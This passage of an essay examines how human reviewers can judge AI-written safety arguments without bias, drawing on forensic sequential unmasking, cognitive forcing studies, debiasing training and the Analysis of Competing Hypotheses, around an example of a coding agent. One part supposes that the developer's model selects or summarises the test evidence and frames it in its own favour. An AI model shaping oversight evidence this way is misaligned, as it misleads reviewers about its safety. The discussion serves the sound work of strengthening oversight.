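Chiang and colleagues (2024) suggest that a language model could offer "genuine opposing viewpoints" without putting any group member at risk. Avoiding that risk is a real advantage, but the word "genuine" is hard to defend when the prompt tells the model which side to attack. The model would have criticised the opposite recommendation just as readily. Participants could also see that the model was playing a part, because the chat showed the devil's advocate as a red skull.

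Whether a model can believe an objection is a difficult philosophical question, but reviewers can ask a more practical one, which is whether the model would have kept quiet if the argument had been sound. Suppose that 20% of safety arguments are unsound. A model with no assigned side, asked only for its verdict, objects to 60% of the unsound arguments and 15% of the sound ones. When it objects, the chance that the argument is unsound rises to

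(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 50%.

When it approves, the chance falls to about 11%. A model assigned to play devil's advocate always objects, so the fact that it objects leaves the chance at 20%. Its objections can still be useful, but only if someone checks whether they are true.

A company could get both kinds of information by asking the model for its own verdict before assigning it a side. The model may not keep to that side, however. *When Roles Fail* (2026) had models analyse political statements as either charitable or critical advocates. A fact that contradicted the statement could make a model abandon the charitable role or even argue the reverse. Facts that supported the statement were less likely to make a model abandon the critical role. Models are therefore fairly dependable devil's advocates, but their critical tone is weak evidence that there is anything to criticise.

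People may discount an AI's objections. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this under social pressure in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" and had each group choose a team leader and a contractor. They gave the juniors reasons to prefer a different option from the seniors. In one condition, a language model posted its own counterarguments every eight turns. In another, the junior could also send the model private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own.

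The model's own counterarguments made juniors feel less marginalised and more satisfied, though the groups' decisions mostly stayed the same. The private channel backfired, with juniors rating psychological safety at 3.17 on average, compared with 4.25 without AI. Several felt the group had ignored their views, and some seniors confirmed it. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. A follow-up, *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), also attributes the problem to seniors discounting the messages as non-human. An earlier paper, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), describes similar reactions, but two of its interview quotes are nearly identical to quotes in the 2026 study, so the two probably share participants.

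The choices in this experiment had no correct answers, so nobody can say whether the seniors were wrong to ignore the objections. But the private channel could cause problems in a safety review. Suppose a junior engineer knows that the agent had too little time in the tests but is nervous about contradicting her managers. If the company's AI presents her concern as its own, the managers will see only the AI's scheduled objection and won't know that it came from someone who has seen the tests.

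Assigned dissent can do serious damage in panels made up entirely of AI reviewers, which some companies will also use. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) gave groups of four AI agents a task in which each held only part of the information, and told some agents to be adversarial. Dissent helped some models, but groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents were right 88.9% of the time with no dissenter and only 30.6% with one. Forcing the agents to disclose what they knew worked much better, and nearly eliminated the failures in both models it was tried on. In the deployment example, the equivalent would be to make the developer state the time limits, tools and difficulty of every test before anyone argues about the results.

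## Judging before reading the model's argument

By the time a devil's advocate speaks or a premortem begins, the reviewer has usually read the document and has the 0.5% figure and the developer's choice of harms in mind. A company could give her the evidence first and the argument later. She could then compare her own judgment with the model's, and would have less bias to correct afterwards. Forensic scientists have developed this idea in the most detail, because police often tell them about the suspect before they examine the evidence.

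### Linear sequential unmasking

After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, FBI examiners said they were "100%" certain that a fingerprint from the case belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, but they were wrong. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) identifies several sources of bias. A computer search had picked out Mayfield's print as similar. The examiners compared the two prints side by side without first analysing each one alone, so seeing a feature in one print made it easier to find in the other. They also knew that Mayfield was on an FBI watch list, and the colleagues who verified the match knew the first examiner's conclusion.

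Sequential unmasking, which a group of scientists proposed for DNA analysis in 2008, addresses the side-by-side comparison. The analyst documents the crime-scene evidence before seeing the suspect's sample. She can change her analysis afterwards as much as she likes, provided she documents the changes. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too permissive, because a log makes biased changes visible without preventing them. Their stricter version, linear sequential unmasking, goes roughly like this:

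1. A case manager holds back information the analyst doesn't need, such as the suspect's criminal record.
2. The analyst examines the crime-scene evidence alone and writes down what she finds.
3. She records how confident she is in that analysis.
4. She sees the suspect's sample, as late in the process as possible.
5. She can then revise her analysis within set limits, and she logs every change.

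A laboratory could limit changes by capping their number, or by letting the analyst add to her first analysis but not delete from it. It could also let her revise tentative judgments fairly freely, but have a second examiner who doesn't know her conclusion review any change to a confident judgment. Dror's team didn't want to ban changes altogether, because the suspect's sample sometimes alerts an analyst to a real oversight.

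A later version, LSU-Expanded, covers work that doesn't involve matching two samples. As Quigley-McBride and colleagues explain, this version orders information by how strongly it suggests a conclusion, how objective it is and how relevant it is to the task. On those criteria, a safety reviewer would start with the test logs and leave the model's conclusion until last.

### Does the order protect the verdict?

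Much evidence shows that context affects forensic judgments. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. In an early demonstration, described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Some of those changes may have been ordinary inconsistency. In another study, cited by Quigley-McBride and colleagues, fingerprint experts changed 10% of their conclusions just from seeing the same prints again.

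Whether judging the evidence first protects the final verdict is a separate question. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (Dror, Wolf and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 252 people recruited through an association of medical examiners. Participants judged four deaths, each from a single gunshot wound. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs, but half got a background story and scene photographs that suggested suicide, while the other half got a story and photographs that suggested homicide. Some saw the autopsy first and others saw the background first, and they recorded a verdict after each stage.

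The background largely determined the final verdicts. With the suicide background, people reached 153 verdicts of suicide and 25 of homicide, and with the homicide background, 10 of suicide and 181 of homicide. When the background came second, 45.4% of verdicts changed between the stages, compared with 16.3% when it came first.

Adding up the published verdicts by order gives a result that is awkward for sequential unmasking:

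| Order | Final verdicts that matched the background |
|---|---|
| Autopsy first, background second | 193 of 262 (74%) |
| Background first, autopsy second | 141 of 272 (52%) |

People who had already recorded a judgment from the autopsy ended up agreeing with the background more often, perhaps because they gave extra weight to whatever they saw last. They may have been right to change their minds, since the background was relevant and photographs of a single wound can provide little evidence about who fired. Many participants skipped questions, and the experiment did not test the full procedure, because nobody limited their revisions or asked them to justify any. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer who writes down her verdict before reading a persuasive safety argument may be no less persuaded by it. The record would show how far she moved, so a colleague could ask her why.

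Tests of whether unmasking makes examiners more accurate are harder to find. Merlino, Al Namer and colleagues (2019) noted in *A Comparison of Gaze Behavior in Sequential Versus Simultaneous Presentation of Signatures* that handwriting examiners had discussed the procedure but nobody had tested it for comparing signatures.

### Objections from forensic practice

Some forensic scientists argue that context makes their decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes Bill Thompson's reply, a mathematical model of the decision. If irrelevant information leads an examiner to declare a match on even slightly weaker evidence, the risk of convicting an innocent person can increase greatly. In the first section's terms, the irrelevant information changes the examiner's criterion without improving discrimination. Thompson's argument doesn't apply to relevant information, which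 can improve discrimination.

Others doubt that the problem is large. A 2014 paper played it down, but *Do Observer Effects Matter?* criticises that paper, partly because its scoring method seemed subjective.

A broader objection is that examiners who know too little about a case will overlook things. Undark's *When does context become bias?* (2025) describes the Sydney Declaration, in which sixteen forensic scientists complained in 2022 that their colleagues had become technicians who analyse evidence without its context. The article gives an example from Scotland, where laboratories had routinely swabbed only the surface of guns. In 2017, a ballistics specialist working with DNA and fingerprint experts took one apart and found blood inside, which led to the identification of a man connected with an illegal firearms network.

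Itiel Dror, who helped devise linear sequential unmasking (LSU), proposes that scientists with full context examine the scene while others analyse the samples with only the information they need. Someone must still decide what information the analysts need, and one of the declaration's authors commented under the article that nobody had assessed the cost. Withholding information is also harder in some jobs than in others. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a literature review, finds it unclear how investigators could use LSU-Expanded at a crime scene.

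Safety reviewers both interpret evidence and decide what evidence to request. Interpreting a test log is like comparing fingerprints, and a reviewer can do it before reading the developer's conclusions. Deciding which logs to request is more like searching a crime scene, and a reviewer who knows nothing about the system will do it badly. A company with two reviewers could have one read everything and decide what to request, while the other judges the evidence before seeing the argument.

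### Scoring the parts before the whole

A reviewer can also delay her overall verdict without hiding anything. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony propose the Mediating Assessments Protocol for decisions such as buying a company. The decision makers list a few key questions in advance and score each one independently, based on the facts. They discuss the overall decision only once they have all the scores, unless they find something that rules the deal out.

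The idea comes from job interviews. In 1956, Daniel Kahneman found that interviewers' overall impressions of Israeli army recruits were poor predictors of later success. He had interviewers score six traits separately, and the simple average of those scores predicted performance better. An intuitive rating was also useful if interviewers gave it after scoring the traits, and combining it with the average worked best. Dozens of later studies support structured interviews, but the evidence for the protocol itself is much weaker. Kahneman and colleagues report that one venture capital firm liked it and that measurable effects would take years to assess.

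When a board considers an acquisition, the team that investigated the deal proposes a rating for each topic, and board members decide individually whether to accept or amend it. A safety review would need to change two details of this procedure. Reviewers should score each part of the argument before seeing the developer's rating, which would anchor them. They should also choose the parts themselves, because the developer's headings help frame the argument.

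Averaging is also riskier here than in hiring. A recruit's energy may make up for poor punctuality, but in the deployment example a long record of clean sessions can't make up for tests that were too restricted. Scores of 9, 9 and 2 out of 10 average nearly 7, even if the 2 is for the claim everything else depends on. Kahneman and colleagues advise against treating all the questions equally and recommend assessing the make-or-break ones first. For the coding agent, that means asking early whether the tests resembled real use.

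According to an extract from Kahneman's later book *Noise*, quoted in *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a main purpose of the method was to reduce noise, meaning random variation between judgments. Pooling several people's judgments also reduces noise, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is *r*. The average of *n* estimates then has a standard deviation of

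10 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

If each reviewer's error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of four reviewers with independent errors (*r* = 0) has a standard deviation of 5 points. If they have all read the same document and their errors correlate at 0.6, it is about 8.4, and even a hundred such reviewers would only reduce it to about 7.8. Averaging also doesn't remove an error they all share, so if the document makes every reviewer 15 points too confident, the average will be too.

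A company should collect written scores before reviewers talk to each other, and preferably before they read the argument. The same goes for anyone who checks the first reviewer's work. Dror's *Biased and Biasing* (2025) describes an Oregon court that excluded a second firearms examiner's verification in 2024 because that examiner had known the first one's conclusions.

### Making people answer before the AI does

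Designers of AI tools have tried similar steps on a smaller scale, called cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick acceptance and make the user think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that made people decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance (following the AI when it was wrong) significantly more than showing explanations did. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, benefited more than others. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) points out that users also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

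Overreliance could have fallen because participants became less willing to accept any recommendation, not because they got better at telling good ones from bad. The participants also saw short recommendations, whereas a safety argument runs to many pages. More recent studies use longer text, but most of them look at people writing with an AI rather than judging an argument it wrote. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), one of these studies, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

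The freelancers who checked a model's answers for Recchia's team had a task closer to safety review. They gave a probability before seeing each answer, yet did no better than they would have by accepting every answer. Because every participant gave a probability first, the study can't show whether doing so helped, but it clearly wasn't enough. A reviewer who has spent a day with the test logs should have a better initial judgment to weigh against the model's argument than a person who knows no Lojban and can only guess.

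Extra effort can also backfire if only one of the possible verdicts requires it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Participants believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had planted the errors. Half only had to mark each figure as right or wrong. The other half also had to correct any figure they marked as wrong, so rejecting the AI's answer took more work than accepting it.

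People who had to supply corrections accepted more of the wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared in a statistical model that controlled for other factors. The extra work seems to have made people more willing to accept figures, with little effect on their ability to tell right ones from wrong ones. That is a problem in a safety review, where accepting an unsound argument is usually worse than rejecting a sound one. A company that asks reviewers for a written justification only when they reject an argument encourages them to approve it. It could ask for equally detailed reasons for either decision. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the answers and another make the corrections.

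Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, but four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which favours anyone inclined to reject. The same scepticism could make reviewers less accurate when most of the safety arguments they see are sound. Participants also caught 82% of simple copying errors, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the rules for what counted as a valid figure to catch. The problem with the coding agent's short tests is more like the second kind of error, because the logs would be accurate but would not support the conclusion drawn from them.

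### The coding agent in the new order

To review the deployment example this way, the reviewer first needs a neutral brief from a colleague. It should state that 50,000 sessions a year are planned, how long a real session lasts and which tools the agent will have. Without those last two facts, she could not interpret a time limit in the test logs.

She starts with the raw test results. The agent failed every test, but she sees that it had less time and fewer tools than it will have in use, so she writes that she is confident the failures are weak evidence of safety. Then she draws 50 of the 3,000 trial sessions at random. If none of them gave the agent a realistic opportunity to do harm, up to about 6% of all the sessions, or 180, might still have done so, by the same rule of dividing 3 by the number of trials. Finding no harm in 180 such sessions would rule out only harm rates above about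 1 in 60 for sessions of that kind. If there were fewer than 180, even higher rates would remain possible.

Next, the reviewer lists the harms that worry her, including faulty code that causes trouble months later. She hasn't yet read the model's argument, which counts only harm within a session, so its definition of harm can't narrow her list.

Then she makes her own estimate. The evidence doesn't support a precise one, so she might write down a 5% chance of a serious incident per year, with a range from 1% to 20% and low confidence.

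She reads the model's text only now. Its estimate of 0.5% is a tenth of hers and below her whole range. She logs any change to her estimate, along with the new fact that justifies it. If the document described an automatic check that blocks dangerous changes, and she could confirm that it works, she should lower her estimate. The 0.5% alone doesn't justify a change, so she keeps her estimate and asks where the model's came from. The results from Beck's team suggest that she should also write a reason for keeping her estimate, because if only changes require a reason, she may leave it alone to save effort.

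Her 5% can also become an anchor. In *Cognitive Bias and the Order of Examination on Skeletal Remains* (Davidson, Rando and Nakhaeizadeh, 2019), 30 students judged the sex of a skeleton with a strongly male pelvis and a skull that looked female or indeterminate. Of the students who examined the skull first, 53% judged the pelvis to be female, against 7% of those who started with the pelvis. In their final judgments, 60% of the skull-first group and 13% of the pelvis-first group decided that the skeleton was female. Burial records indicate a man, although nobody has checked the DNA. The fuller report, *Cognitive bias and the order of examination in forensic anthropological non-metric methods* (2021), notes that the pelvis is the better indicator of sex, so the students who began with the skull let weaker evidence affect how they read stronger evidence. This was a small pilot study with one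 skeleton, but it is a reason for the reviewer to begin with the most informative evidence. If she had started with the 3,000 clean sessions, she might have read the test logs more generously. Recording a range and a low confidence may also make it easier for her to abandon the 5% when she learns more.

A more serious limit is that the model may have selected or summarised the "raw" evidence, as Anthropic's models already do with training transcripts. If the coding agent's model chose the 50 sessions, the calculation above would be invalid, because it assumes a random sample. If the model summarised the test logs, it might have left out the time limit and other details that looked minor. The model's framing would then shape the reviewer's judgment before she read its argument, and she might trust that judgment more because it felt like her own. She therefore needs the original logs, a sample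 she draws herself, and a list of every test the developer ran, including abandoned ones.

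## Training and checklists, and whether they transfer

Reviewing evidence in a fixed order requires a colleague to write the neutral brief and check the log. Training is supposed to make the reviewer look for contrary evidence on her own, even when no procedure tells her to. For that to work, the effect has to last after the course ends, which researchers call retention, and transfer to tasks she didn't practise.

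Near transfer means doing better on new problems that resemble the training ones, such as fresh questions in the same quiz format. Far transfer means doing better on a different kind of task in a different setting, ideally when people don't know that anyone is measuring their bias. A safety reviewer would show near transfer by better judging another invented argument in the training room, and far transfer by better judging a real one six months later, a week before a release.

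Even long professional training often doesn't carry over. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of weather forecasters, who know how much to trust their rain forecasts but are overconfident about general knowledge. Physicians, like untrained patients, change their minds about a treatment when it is described by its death rate instead of its survival rate.

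### Games and videos

Morewedge's team tested much shorter training in two experiments funded by a US intelligence research agency. They randomly assigned people recruited in Pittsburgh to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. Both explained three biases and suggested remedies, such as considering alternative explanations. The game also prompted players to make biased decisions while they searched for a missing neighbour, showed them how biased they had been, and gave them practice problems with feedback.

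The first experiment covered confirmation bias and two biases in judging oneself and other people. Of the 243 people who finished the training session, 196 took another test eight weeks later. The second experiment covered anchoring and two other biases. It had 238 people at first and 192 after twelve weeks. The table shows how far bias scores fell from their pre-training level, in standard deviations (*d*).

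| Bias measured | Game, at once | Game, weeks later | Video, at once | Video, weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| All three in experiment 1 | 1.68 | 1.11 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| All three in experiment 2 | 1.74 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 1.07 |

These are large effects for an hour of training, but everyone in the comparison was trained in some way, so part of the drop in bias may come from taking the test again. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes a later experiment that included people who watched an unrelated video. They were also less biased eight weeks later, though the drop was smaller than with the games.

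Korteling and colleagues also dismiss the anchoring results as meaningless because answers to different anchoring questions agreed so poorly with each other. That seems too harsh, because although a noisy scale is bad at ranking individuals, noise alone would tend to hide an average improvement, not create one. It is still unclear how closely the questions relate to anchoring on a figure in a long document.

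In the first experiment, people who watched the video recognised and named the biases better than people who played the game (69 against 59 points out of 100), but they showed more bias themselves. Knowing what confirmation bias is evidently does little to prevent it. The game's extra practice and feedback may explain its advantage, although the game also lasted twice as long and taught some rules of logic and statistics that the video left out.

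The game taught players about three forms of confirmation bias, and the test included three more. After eight weeks, players had also improved on the untaught forms, by 0.65 standard deviations. This is encouraging, but it is evidence of near transfer only. The players were answering short questions about bias in a study of bias, which is very different from noticing that something is missing from the coding agent's safety argument.

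### The unannounced racing case

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) offered the first of the two games to graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school. The students' regular courses also included a business case about a motor-racing team, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Nobody told them that the case was related to the game.

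Each student had to decide whether to race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw at a guaranteed cost. The payoffs favoured racing if failure was unlikely. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and seemed inconclusive on its own. A second graph showed the temperatures of races without a failure. A student who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold.

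In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 58.8% of the 182 students who had already played the game chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who hadn't. The article says trained students were 29% less likely to make the wrong choice, but the journal's online abstract gives 19%, which matches these percentages (13.4 / 72.2 ≈ 19%). Korteling and colleagues treat the 19% as the share of students who showed transfer and call it too low to be substantial. The difference was about 13 percentage points, which makes their point slightly stronger.

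Students were grouped by the training date they chose, so the groups may have differed from the start. Trained students scored higher on a test of whether people check their intuitive answers, though the training itself could have caused that. The effect remained after adjusting for this score, grades and other characteristics. It also remained when comparing only students who had played within a day or so of the case, but that left just 50 people. The team had not preregistered its analysis, and Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti (2024) acknowledge in *Rewiring decision-making* that the finding rests on a single field experiment and needs replication.

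The evidence that the benefit lasts is weak. Among the 57 students who had played the game at least six weeks before the case, 63.2% chose to race, which was not significantly worse than the 56.8% among those who had played more recently. But it was only 9 points better than the untrained group, with a standard error of about 8 points, so the data are also consistent with the benefit having disappeared by then.

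Korteling and colleagues suggest that the students had learned a "trick" of looking for disconfirming evidence whenever they saw a hypothesis to test. Their wider tendency to favour what they already believed might not have changed. Even a trick would be useful if reviewers applied it reliably to safety arguments.

A more serious problem is that withdrawing was always the right answer. Suppose the training only made students stricter, shifting their criterion just enough to reduce acceptance of a bad race from 72.2% to 58.8%. On the signal detection model, the same shift would reduce acceptance of a good race from 90% to about 82%. If the training instead improved students' ability to tell good races from bad ones, that rate could have stayed at 90%. Nobody can tell which happened without a version of the case in which racing was safe.

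Sellier and colleagues considered whether training had merely made students more cautious. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, but confidence didn't account for the difference in choices. Caution could still explain it, because someone can demand more evidence before racing and be equally confident in the resulting decision. The students' written reasons do little to rule this out. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07 for untrained students) but not significantly more against it, and they paid no more attention to temperature, which was the key to the case.

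The same ambiguity arises with Bad News, a game meant to teach people to recognise misinformation. In four replications of an earlier study, playing it reduced belief in true tweets as much, or nearly as much, as belief in false ones.

Still, the racing case is a much better model of safety review than a quiz, because students had to make a high-stakes decision from a document that made the wrong choice attractive, with no reminder about bias. The main difference is that the students had both graphs in their packet, while a safety reviewer has to ask for the logs.

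### Longer courses and real forecasts

In 2021, Korteling's team found only one study of far transfer, the racing case. After removing duplicates, they screened 52 articles and kept twelve that tested people at least two weeks after training. Eleven of the twelve used games or videos, and many covered the same biases. The team concluded that there was too little evidence that such training would substantially improve decisions in real life. They searched for work on bias specifically and excluded studies of better decision making in general, so their conclusion doesn't cover every way of teaching people to reason.

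For example, the twelve don't include the forecasting study in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016). Chang, Chen and colleagues gave forecasters less than an hour of training in probability judgment. Over four years of tournaments on world events, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were consistently 6 to 11% better than a control group's. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The gain was modest, but it was in accuracy about real events, which the games never measured. However, the forecasters had practised the skill the tournament scored, and they learned how their questions turned out, whereas a safety reviewer may never find out whether the argument she rejected was sound.

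The most encouraging result on discrimination comes from a university course. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 113 students in a semester of critical thinking with 284 in other introductory philosophy classes. The course taught five rules. It began with easy cases that led students to commit to each rule in public, then spent the rest of the semester teaching them to recognise harder cases where the same rule applied. The rule about causes was "Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls".

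In the test, students read a short statement of facts and a conclusion, and rated how much reason the facts gave to accept the conclusion, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). Five arguments broke one of the rules. The researchers included two other, reasonable arguments to check whether the course had only made students sceptical. The table averages the published results, leaving out the argument about the gambler's fallacy, which students rated low at the start.

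| Group and time | Four unsound arguments | Two sound arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking, start | 4.9 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| Critical thinking, end | 2.1 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Other classes, start | 5.0 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Other classes, end | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Critical thinking, 16 months later | 2.7 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Other classes, 16 months later | 4.6 | 5.2 | 0.6 |

At the start, neither group rated the sound arguments much higher than the unsound ones. By the end, the trained students rated the sound arguments almost 3 points higher, and most of that gap remained on new questions 16 months later. A general rise in suspicion would have lowered both sets of ratings by similar amounts.

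Only 94 students took the last test, including 28 from the course, and they may have been more motivated than the rest. Students had chosen their own classes, one of the researchers taught the course, and only one question tested each rule. The format was always a statement of facts followed by a conclusion, which may have prompted students to look for one of the five mistakes. Still, the task resembles safety review more closely than most in this field, because students judged whether stated facts supported a conclusion. The coding agent's short tests don't exactly break any of the five rules, and a semester of training is a lot to ask of a company's reviewers.

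### The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have tried to reduce bias with written procedures as well as training. One of the best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the American intelligence specialist Richards Heuer developed. It works like an elaborate checklist:

1. List the possible explanations, which should exclude each other and preferably cover every possibility.
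2. List the evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rate every combination from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to distinguish the hypotheses.
5. Add up only the *negative* ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is the most likely.
6. Check how much the conclusion depends on a few important items.
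7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one.
8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be wrong.

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer describes the technique of that name (ACH) as "a surprisingly effective, proven process". The US government made structured techniques of this kind mandatory for intelligence work in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) reported in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that there was little rigorous evidence that ACH worked.

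Their experiment used 50 British intelligence analysts, with about 14 months' experience on average. A random half took a half-day course in ACH and then used it on the task. The other half used any approach they liked and took the course afterwards. Everyone had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, from the size of each tribe and twelve facts about him, such as his age and the languages he spoke. The materials stated how common each characteristic was in each tribe, so the problem had a correct answer. The man most likely belonged to the Conda tribe (46%), followed by Dengo (31%), Bango (15%) and Acanda (8%).

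The analysts without ACH gave slightly more accurate probabilities. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, went through the same analysts' written work to see what they had done:

| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well evidence distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
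| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The matrix made analysts more thorough, but neither group did much better than guessing, which would be right a quarter of the time. The most worrying result is that the number of analysts who used the tribes' sizes fell from 13 to 3. ACH has no step for considering how common each possibility was to begin with, and analysts who followed it seem to have left that information out. Someone who did everything else perfectly but ignored the tribes' sizes would have narrowly picked Acanda, the least likely of the four.

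The scoring rule also ignores supporting evidence. As Mandel and colleagues point out, this means a hypothesis with four strongly supporting facts and one strongly opposing fact ranks below a hypothesis with almost no support and one mildly opposing fact. Only five of the analysts trained in ACH followed the rule, and 19 counted supporting evidence too, which is arguably more sensible. All but one scored the evidence inconsistently, partly because the method's guidance never clearly defines "consistent".

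The analysts had no reason to favour any tribe at the start, so the experiment was a better test of accuracy than of confirmation bias. Dhami and colleagues cite a study of 24 people in which ACH reduced confirmation bias only among those without analytic experience. Those with experience were less biased to begin with. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), which used criminal evidence, found no bias for ACH to reduce, and its participants also failed to apply the method properly.

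Adjusting the British analysts' estimates after they had finished did help. Mandel and colleagues changed each analyst's probabilities to obey basic rules, such as adding up to 100%, and then averaged them across analysts. Together, these steps cut the average error by 61%. The method needs no training but, like any averaging, it works only if the analysts' mistakes differ.

In the deployment example, the result of ACH would depend on how the reviewer worded the alternative to "the agent can't do serious damage". If she wrote "the agent can do serious damage", she would probably count the failed tests as evidence against it and accept the developer's conclusion. If she wrote "the agent can do serious damage, but the tests were too restricted to show it", the failed tests and the 3,000 easy sessions would fit both hypotheses equally well. At step 4 she would then correctly remove nearly all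 the evidence in the document. But she would have to suspect the flaw before she could use the matrix to see how much it mattered.

### Warnings and incentives

A general warning that a model's safety argument could anchor or mislead reviewers may not help much. Korteling and colleagues note that teaching people about biases in the abstract has not been enough to reduce them, and instructions to be fair did no better in the death penalty experiment. A warning is more likely to work if it names something specific to check, such as whether the trial sessions were hard enough.

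Incentives work best when people already know what to do. Morewedge and colleagues cite a study in which school cafeterias halved the price of fresh fruit and sold four times as much. But someone who doesn't know how she is biased may respond to an incentive by putting more effort into the wrong method, which can make the bias worse. Incentives can also change what people consider acceptable. When Israeli daycare centres introduced a small fine for late pickups, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for.

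Paying safety reviewers for every flaw they report would mostly lower their standard for calling something a flaw. To reward accuracy instead, the company would need to test them on arguments it already knew to be sound or unsound, and penalise them for rejecting sound arguments as well as for accepting unsound ones.

### Training reviewers to recognise a flaw

Where training carried over to new problems, people had usually practised on varied cases and found out when they were wrong. Both the game and the critical thinking course worked this way. The course also mixed the rules together, so students had to work out which one applied. The analysts had half a day to learn a complicated method with a vague rating scale, then had to use all of it at once. These comparisons are rough because the studies differ in many other ways. Only the comparison between the game and the video used random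 assignment, and even there the game took longer and had more content.

A company could build its own course on the same lines. Reviewers would judge a few dozen short safety arguments, some sound and some with a planted flaw, and get the answer after each one. Each type of flaw would appear in more than one setting. For example, tests with too little time might appear in a case about a coding agent and again in one about biological research. Some months later, the company could check whether the training transferred by adding two more arguments, one sound and one flawed, to each reviewer's ordinary work without announcing it. The racing case was also unannounced, which was its best feature, but it had no version in which racing was safe. With only two arguments per reviewer, the company would need to combine results from many reviewers to estimate d′.

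The company doesn't need to rely on transfer for flaws it already knows are common. Trained reviewers struggle most to recognise that a rule applies, and a checklist can remove that step. One line could read: "For each test, how much time and which tools did the agent have, and what will it have in use?" A reviewer who has never run a capability test can ask for those facts and compare them. This line is far more specific than ACH's instruction to list the hypotheses, or than the questions that a model wrote for Recchia's freelancers, most of which produced nothing useful.

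A specific list covers only the flaws its author thought of. The analysts forgot the tribes' sizes, which suggests that people may neglect whatever a procedure leaves out. The reviewer should therefore write down her own concerns before she opens the checklist. She should also check the document's answers against the original logs, in case the developer's model had seen the list.

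## Reviewing safety cases by searching for defeaters

Safety engineers worried about confirmation bias in safety cases long before anyone wrote one for an AI model. In 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the loss, concluded in the Nimrod Review (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk in time. Those who prepared the actual case had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for 30 years, and they treated the case as paperwork. A reviewer could easily make the same assumption about the coding agent because of its 3,000 clean sessions.

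Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who warned that a compelling safety case can hide plausible failures, thinks the format is part of the cause. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will interpret ambiguous evidence as support. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is *unsafe* instead.

Defenders of safety cases reply that every approval rests on some argument, and that a written one at least gives critics something specific to attack. Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them. He recommended making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases", which is close to Anthropic's "risk reports", but a new name doesn't change who writes the document. Leveson and her critics largely agree that reviewers should search hard for defeaters.

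### Rebutting, undermining and undercutting

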